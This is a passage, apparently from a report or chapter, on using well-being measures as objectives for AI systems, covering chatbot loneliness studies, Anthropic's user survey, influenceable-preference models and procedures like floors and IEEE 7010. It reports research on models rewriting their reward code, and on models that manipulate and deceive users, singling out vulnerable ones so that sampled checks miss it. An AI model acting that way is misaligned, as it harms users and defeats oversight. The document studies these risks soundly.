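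People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever the voice or topic. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

A newer trial did randomise whether people used AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and had them give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). People who took the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

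Few of these users resembled Leo. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and several said that during the break they asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI. An assistant that answers a question about a spreadsheet may therefore also prevent a conversation with a colleague. A satisfaction rating would not record this, because the user got a good answer and never knew what the conversation would have been like. However, participants knew they were supposed to be taking a break, which could have made them more sociable or changed how they answered, and p-values of 0.03 and 0.02 are only suggestive.

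### Anthropic's survey

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) seems at first to contradict these trials. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and surveyed 624 of them again in September. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), time spent with Claude, number of conversations and length of time as a user had almost no relationship with reported well-being. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports no sign of lower well-being even among the heaviest 1 per cent of users.

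Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) describes a survey in which people who used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, reported higher well-being on all four measures: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. The strongest correlation, with self-knowledge, was 0.36, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation between people. Some of that correlation may come from how people use rating scales, since a person who habitually picks high numbers will look both deliberate and self-aware.

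Between March and September, average self-rated capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, while the other three measures did not change significantly. The fall was 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) adds that the fall was smaller in each older age group and could be due to chance among people aged 35 or over. Support fell most for the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, so Anthropic thinks people felt they were progressing more slowly, and doubts that they had lost ability. In interviews, 25 per cent of the youngest group mentioned a skill that had got worse, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 or over.

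None of this can show how Claude affected anyone. Changes in use did not explain the fall, and people who used Claude more over the six months felt slightly more capable, if anything. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could lower their confidence for a while. Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists the other limits. There was no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and participants were paid volunteers who tended to use Claude heavily and have paid plans. Only 28 per cent completed the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut down because Claude was making them unhappy, the results would understate that effect.

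The survey's results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues' trial. If people with absorbing jobs use AI more and are happier to begin with, a small harm from AI could cancel out their advantage and leave no correlation between use and well-being. Users may also not notice what they have lost. Only 4 per cent of Anthropic's participants said that AI was replacing some human contact, but people in the trial turned to others once they gave up AI. The trial deserves more weight on whether AI use causes loneliness because it randomly assigned people to stop using AI, although it was much shorter.

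### Raising the score by changing the person

Leo's life affects how he feels, his feelings affect how he answers a survey, and his answers go into a database that supplies the score. A system can raise the score by changing any of these, and the later ones are often easier to change than his life.

It could start with what he expects. Suppose his rating is

r = 5 + L − E,

where L is how well his life is going and E is how well he thinks it should be going. If L is 6 and E is 8, he answers 3. To bring the rating up to 6, the company could improve his life to 9, which would probably mean rebuilding his friendships. Or the chatbot could gently persuade him over some months that most adults have no close friends, until E drops to 5. This is adaptive preference produced on purpose. A hedonist would count some of it as a real gain, since disappointment hurts, but on most objective lists nothing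 has improved.

A system can also change what people mean by their survey answers. In Anthropic's survey, people who said they had lost a skill rated their capabilities no lower than other respondents did, though they rated their relationships lower. HuffPost Greece reports the researchers' guess that many people now count whatever they can do with AI's help as part of what they can do. If that is right, the same question measured something different before and after people came to rely on the tool. A company could then see steady self-ratings of capability while its users' unaided skill declined, much as the Turkish students failed to notice that GPT Base had lowered their exam marks.

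In the extreme case, a system could wirehead people, or it could take control of its own reward, which AI researchers also call wireheading. With a well-being objective, the second kind could mean editing the database and leaving Leo alone. In a 2024 experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could game in progressively worse ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, it rewrote the code to increase its reward. The setting was artificial and the behaviour was very rare, but nobody had trained the model to tamper with that code.

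### Whose judgement the system should follow

Changing what someone wants is harder to rule out than tampering with a database, because the person may sincerely approve of the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Instead of scoring every action with one fixed function, as ordinary models of this kind do, their model makes the score also depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change.

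Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original self scores the first exposure at −100, and his new self scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after n exposures is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third exposure on. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

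Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it causes other problems, such as clickbait, which gets an immediate click and lowers the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead learns not to show clickbait, but no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

It is also unsafe to rely on what someone wanted at the start. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimised for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

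| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Any means of winning final approval pays, even in a single step |
| The person at the start | Derek is stuck as a poet, and later changes of mind don't count |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone develop better judgement, and may still influence them badly |
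| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may have almost nothing it is allowed to do |
| The person now, with no thought for later | The system shows clickbait |
| One version of the person that designers think is right | Designers must choose it, and pursuing its wishes may still turn the person into someone else |
| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

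The last row is their own proposal. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as what would have happened without the system. A tutor might pass, since Chloe would probably be glad to understand algebra however her tastes developed. But the rule gives a veto to every version of the person the system could produce, including bad ones. If the chatbot can turn Leo into someone who despises company, that possible Leo can block any help with his friendships.

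Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help one another acceptably without solving this problem. Parents and teachers change what children want all the time, and we can usually tell good cases from bad. That seems right, but it is less reassuring for a system that influences millions of people and gets feedback only on whether they liked it.

Later work went in two directions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argued that preferences are the wrong target. They proposed that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected have agreed on. A company could then forbid a chatbot from isolating Leo without first deciding which Leo is the real one, but people would still have to agree on the standards.

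Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the danger by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so quality checks on a random sample of conversations would mostly have found good behaviour. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his week. Using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler. Simulated users are probably easier to fool than real ones, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in deployed products.

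### Signs that the measure is failing

A company can look for most of these failures if it keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the old version and collects some data that it never uses for training. The following results should make it suspicious:

- Ratings rise straight away, but outcomes a month or more later are no better than in the group on the old version. For Leo, the outcome might be how often he sees anyone. For Chloe, it might be a test without the assistant.
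- The gain disappears on a second instrument. If life satisfaction goes up, a diary of the day's feelings or a report from a friend should usually show some improvement too. If answers to calibration questions such as the grey circles have also shifted, users may only be answering differently.
- Most of the gain comes from people who depend on the product. If 5 per cent of users go up by 4 points and nobody else changes, the average rises by 0.2 and looks like a modest benefit for everyone. The company should group people by how much they used the product before the change, because the change itself may have made some of them heavy users.
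- Unhappy users have left. If 100 people average 6 and the 20 who answered 3 stop responding, the average for the rest is 6.75, although nobody's life has improved.
- People approve of the change only after living with it. Users who haven't yet had the new version can look at a description of what it does to people, and those who have can judge it again after a few weeks without it. Either group might be mistaken, but if both object, the approval of current users is weak evidence.
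- Something outside the score is getting worse, such as sleep or time with friends. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result makes this the sign to look for even when everything the company set out to measure is improving.

Finding no difference is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the one in the Facebook trial, a company needs roughly 1,600 people in each group who are still responding when the delayed outcomes are measured.

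## Using well-being measures without a single metric

A company that collects data on delayed outcomes, from second instruments and from comparison groups can use it to check a score, and can also base decisions on it directly without combining the measures into a total. It could set minimum levels, rank one option above another only when it is better on every measure, make the system uncertain about its objective, let each user choose the objective, or have the people affected choose what to measure. Each of these procedures avoids some problems of a universal metric, but somebody still has to make the difficult judgements.

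### Floors

A floor is a minimum score on one measure, and no gain on another measure can make up for falling below it. The demanding study assistant, which beat the gentle one on the arithmetic mean, left Chloe with a score of 1 for friendships. If the company rejects every design that leaves friendships below 3, it rejects the demanding assistant, whichever formula it uses to compare the rest.

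Ruan and colleagues apply floors to groups as well as to parts of life. They would block an AI project if any substantially affected group suffered an unacceptable loss, or if a feasible alternative design did better. They also think the organisation that deploys the system should not set the thresholds alone. In their hypothetical firm, AI raises output but workers lose autonomy and security. The firm would run a twelve-month pilot in which business units adopt the technology at different times, so the later adopters can serve as a comparison group. Its redesign might guarantee retraining or raise pay, and the firm would then measure again against the same baseline.

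Floors also limit the damage when a system optimises. The assistant scored only on study pushed Chloe's time with friends towards zero. With a floor of three hours for friends, it would stop once study took up seven of her ten free hours. The value of her week would then be 3.04, not far below the best possible 3.22. But the assistant would still reduce her time with friends to exactly three hours, because time above the floor does not raise its score. The company should therefore set each floor at a level where it would be content for users to stay. Floors also protect only the goods that the company has thought to measure.

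A floor can give strange results for designs that score close to it. If the floor is 3 for everything, a design that scores 2.9 on friendships and 10 on the rest loses to one that scores 3 throughout. Measurement error also matters a lot near the floor. If scores have a standard error of 1, a design whose true level is half a point above the floor will fail about 31 per cent of the time, and one half a point below will pass at the same rate.

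Some people start below the floor. If Leo's friendships score 1 and the best available design would raise them to 2, a floor of 3 rules out every design. The company would need another rule for him, such as choosing the design that brings him closest to the floor.

### Ranking only the clear cases

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A cautious company could let its system rank options only by dominance, and refer every other choice to people. Suppose three designs have these scores:

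| Design | Learning | Friendships |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 8 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 6 |

P dominates R. Q is better than P for learning but worse for friendships, so P and Q are unranked, as are Q and R. If the company requires a score of at least 6 on both measures, Q is eliminated and P is the best remaining design.

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each measure. Stretching the steps of a scale, changing its units or moving its zero makes no difference, so the company avoids most of the technical problems of building an index. Anyone who thinks more learning and more friendship are both good should also accept the result, whatever weights they give the two.

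However, dominance settles few choices. If two options had independent random scores on k measures, the chance that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 50 per cent with two measures but only about 3 per cent with six, the number of dimensions that Ruan and colleagues use. Real measures often rise and fall together, which makes dominance more likely, but designs that reach a final shortlist usually each have at least one advantage over the others, which makes it less likely.

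The company can settle more cases by agreeing on a range of weights. If learning has weight w and friendships have the rest, P scores 7 and Q scores

8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w,

so P is ahead whenever w is below two thirds. People who would set w anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 can all choose P without settling their disagreement about w.

Treating unranked options as equally good is a mistake because it can leave a system with a worse option than it started with. The system might replace P with Q because neither is better, then replace Q with R for the same reason, even though P dominates R. Options that are on a par, like Chang's pie and sorbet, create the same problem. To avoid it, the system has to keep a record of the options it has given up and reject any option that one of them dominates.

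Referring the remaining choices to people takes their time, and they may choose badly. Eckersley warns that people are often too reluctant to question the output of decision-support tools. A reviewer who receives hundreds of cases a day may approve whichever option appears first. Eckersley also points out that supervisors who repeatedly compare options two at a time can produce the same contradictions as a formal ranking.

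### Uncertain objectives

Someone who can't say which of two outcomes is better may lack information or may think them about equally good. Eckersley adds that the person may have conflicting aims with no acceptable rate for trading one off against another. In 2019 he observed that learning systems allowed for the first two explanations but not the third, and that they still built a complete ranking of outcomes.

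Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives starts from Arrhenius's theorems. Since people disagree about which condition to give up, he thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system that makes high-stakes decisions. He would have the objective represent the uncertainty instead, and he considers two ways of doing this.

In one version, the objective leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" if the ranking leaves open the comparison that the condition was meant to settle. He proves that in any circle of conditions like the one about populations, at least two must be uncertainly satisfied. If only one comparison is left open, the other conditions form a chain that settles it, as the population example showed.

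In that example, a designer could leave open the two comparisons that involve the smallest of the four populations, the 1,000 very well-off people. The system could then rank the three larger populations against one another, but not against the smallest. This reasonably describes what many people feel about the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't help answer the question that made the case difficult.

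In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 1. With n conditions, at least one must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. For the four conditions about populations, this minimum is 25 per cent.

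Even carefully chosen probabilities may not determine which population the system should choose. Suppose it gives a 25 per cent chance to each of four rankings, and each ranking breaks a different condition. Every condition then holds with a probability of 75 per cent, but each of the four populations comes top in exactly one ranking, so all four are equally likely to be best. If the system instead compares the populations in pairs and follows the more probable answer, it goes round the original circle, with 75 per cent support at every step.

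According to Eckersley, a system that has no clear answer could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research that might settle the question. He admits that none of these is ideal. If the system has a probability that each option is best, it could choose the most probable one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

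An obvious objection is that weights return through whatever rule the system uses to act. Suppose the company is unsure whether to judge its designs by learning or by friendships, and gives these objectives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Design P has an expected score of 7, and Q has

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1.

The system chooses Q, as it would if its objective were fixed as a weighted average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If it instead chooses the option most likely to be best, it also picks Q, and would do so even if Q scored zero on friendships. Doing nothing also favours one design, whichever is already in use.

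This objection succeeds against any rule that always turns the probabilities into an action. It is weaker against a rule that refers close cases to people, but the designers must still choose what counts as close. Learning leads friendships by 40 percentage points here, so the system would ask for supervision if the required margin were 50 points and choose Q by itself if it were 30.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems would be safer if they were uncertain about their objectives. He expects that a powerful system certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower people and other agents who might get in its way, while an uncertain one would do so only if they threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and the example of P and Q gives some reason for doubt. A system that maximises an expected score behaves just like one that is certain of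 the average, unless it can learn more about the objective by asking. Any added safety would therefore have to come from the ability to ask, or from the rule about when to ask.

### Letting each person set the objective

If people disagree about what makes a life go well, a company could let each user decide what the assistant should pursue for them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result straight away.

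In the new mode, the user would choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Days or weeks later, the company would contact users who had agreed to follow-up and ask about things like regret and progress towards their goals. It would use the answers only for evaluation at first, and for training if they turned out to be valid measures.

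Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant to interpret ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but after weeks of such replies the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation. With little effort, a company could train against this by scoring each reply on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. With more effort, it could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The method that takes the most effort is to compare whole series of conversations by whether users later felt regret or had a clearer view of their situation. The scores for individual replies are again proxies, and Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would have to check them against real outcomes.

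The proposal includes several safeguards against paternalism. When the assistant disagrees with a user, it has to give a brief reason based on evidence or the user's stated goals. The user can overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode. The company has to publish what each mode optimises for and repeat its tests after major updates. Anderson and colleagues concede that this would not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want audits of those choices too. The mode is still a proposal, and they report no trial of it.

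In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue for AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. They compare AI safety to psychology before it began to study good lives as well as mental illness. They reject any single ideal of flourishing and want users and communities to define their own. They contrast "consented guidance", where someone authorises a system to help them act on their deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", where others define those goals for them. They suggest measuring success partly by whether an assistant helps a person finish a task and build the skills to do it alone later.

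This approach is not entirely neutral. Laukkonen and colleagues would favour values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, which some political and religious traditions rank below other goods. They acknowledge that designers must make a moral choice when values fundamentally conflict, and they propose spreading that choice across many institutions and communities so that no single laboratory makes it for everybody. This would limit the harm from any one bad definition of flourishing, but communities can also be paternalistic towards their own members.

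Leo's case shows that consent is not always enough. Suppose he says in January that he wants to see his friends more, and chooses the coach. In March he tells it to drop the subject. Under the safeguards, his March instruction prevails, even if months of pleasant conversation with the chatbot have changed what he wants. If he had never said that he missed his friends, he would probably not have switched the mode on. Anderson and colleagues would have the chatbot watch for signs such as lost sleep or growing dependence, and respond by slowing the conversation down or asking whether he wants a different role. That could help people who have already chosen the mode, but those who most need it may be the least likely to choose it.

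Personal objectives also don't specify how to treat other people. An assistant could help Leo reach his goals by writing messages that manipulate his brother. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add constraints on harm to others, and check whether the assistant agrees more with some groups than with others. Personal objectives can't determine who should get a shared resource either. If forty patients each tell their assistants to get one of a clinic's ten appointments, the clinic needs a rule for comparing patients, which brings back the problem of choosing a social welfare function.

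### Letting affected people shape the indicators

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has published a procedure for involving people other than users. IEEE 7010 is a voluntary "recommended practice" for assessing how an AI system affects well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who belonged to the group that wrote it, describe five activities:

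1. The organisation works out what the system is for, who might use it and whom else it might affect. It then asks those people, in interviews or focus groups, what benefits and harms they expect.
2. It chooses a set of indicators, mostly from established measures of well-being, and records why it chose each one. It displays them side by side on a dashboard.
3. It collects data before people use the system and at intervals afterwards, both from those affected and from a similar population.
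4. It looks for changes and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process, revising the indicators as it learns more.

The indicators come from twelve domains: affect, life satisfaction, psychological well-being, health, work, education, economy, community, culture, government, human settlements and the environment. For a school product, Schiff and colleagues would expect a company to consult students, teachers, parents and administrators. Chloe's parents might mention that she is sleeping badly, and her friends might mention that they hardly see her. Consulting these people has an advantage over using a list that engineers draw up alone, because optimisation does the most harm to goods that the objective omits.

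The organisation still makes the final choice of indicators, and the procedure does not specify how to respond to mixed results. A company could complete all five activities, find that learning had improved but sleep had worsened, and carry on as before. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to show that a particular product caused a change. The comparison population helps, but people who choose a product may differ from those who don't.

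There is little public evidence that anyone has used the procedure. Schiff and colleagues reported no case studies in 2020, when the standard had just come out. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes it, but neither listing shows that a company has changed a product because of the standard. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* aims to continue the work with practical guides and pilot projects, but has not yet reported results.

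There is more evidence that the public can help write a model's principles. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project with Anthropic in which about a thousand people, chosen to be demographically representative, drafted principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its published rules for model behaviour, but rejected some proposals as too risky. These projects show that consultation can change a model, but they didn't measure how its users fared, and the companies kept the final decision.

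### What each procedure leaves unsolved

| Procedure | What it needs | Who decides | Failure it avoids | Failure it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | A measure and a minimum for each good | Whoever sets the minimums | A gain in one part of life hides a collapse in another | Goods that nobody measures can still collapse |
| Dominance ranking | The order of options on each measure | Reviewers, in most hard cases | Results depend on arbitrary units or weights | All the measures may miss what matters |
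| Uncertain objective | Probabilities and a rule for acting on them | Designers, and people who review close cases | The system commits itself to one disputed theory | Weights return through the rule for acting |
| Personal objective | Informed users and delayed follow-up | Each user | Everyone gets the same weights | Wishes may have adapted, and users' goals may conflict |
| IEEE 7010 | Consultation, baseline data and a comparison population | The organisation, after consultation | Designers overlook effects on other people | Mixed results have no agreed answer |

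A company can combine several of these. It could consult the people affected about indicators and floors, discard designs that fall below a floor or that another design dominates, and have a panel choose among the rest. Goodhart's law would still apply to each measure, as it does to a total. Raising six measures by flattery or selective surveying is probably harder than raising one, but a system that searches widely may find a way.

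Another remaining problem is that people use rating scales differently. If the company treats each user's rating as a separate measure, it can use dominance without comparing Ana's points with Chloe's. But Ana prefers Design A and the other two prefer Design B, so neither design dominates. With thousands of users, somebody will almost always prefer the other design.

### The case for a single number

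Separate measures make it easy to be inconsistent. Suppose Chloe scores 6 for both learning and friendship. One panel approves a change that raises her learning score by one point and lowers her friendship score by two, which takes her to 7 and 4. Later, another panel approves a change that raises friendship by one point and lowers learning by two. She ends up at 5 and 5, worse off on both measures, although each panel may have had sensible reasons. If both panels had used the same exchange rate between learning and friendship, they could not have approved both changes.

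The same inconsistency can waste public money. Britain's National Health Service uses QALYs to compare treatments, as Eckersley notes, while the US Environmental Protection Agency values reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay to avoid similar risks. Suppose a hospital pays £50,000 per QALY for one treatment and turns down another that costs £10,000 per QALY. Moving £50,000 from the first to the second would lose one QALY and gain five. Managers who had ten separate measures for each treatment might not notice that they could make this gain.

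A single number also makes it easier to hold a company to account. If the company names one measure before a trial, outsiders can see whether it went up. If it tracks twelve independent indicators and each has a 5 per cent chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will. The company can then publicise only that indicator. Floors and dominance rules guard against this only if the company publishes them in advance and reports every measure.

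Finally, a panel still makes trade-offs when it has no explicit weights. If it chooses Q over P, it accepts a loss of two points in friendships for a gain of one in learning. Published weights let people see the exchange rate and object to it. Ruan and colleagues criticise the WELLBY because a single life-satisfaction score gives little sign of which part of life is getting worse. That is a good reason to publish the separate measures alongside the total, but not to stop calculating the total. A company can also calculate the total without letting a system maximise it. For example, it could report that Q scores 7.1 and P scores 7, show the learning and friendship scores behind both figures, and still let a panel choose P.
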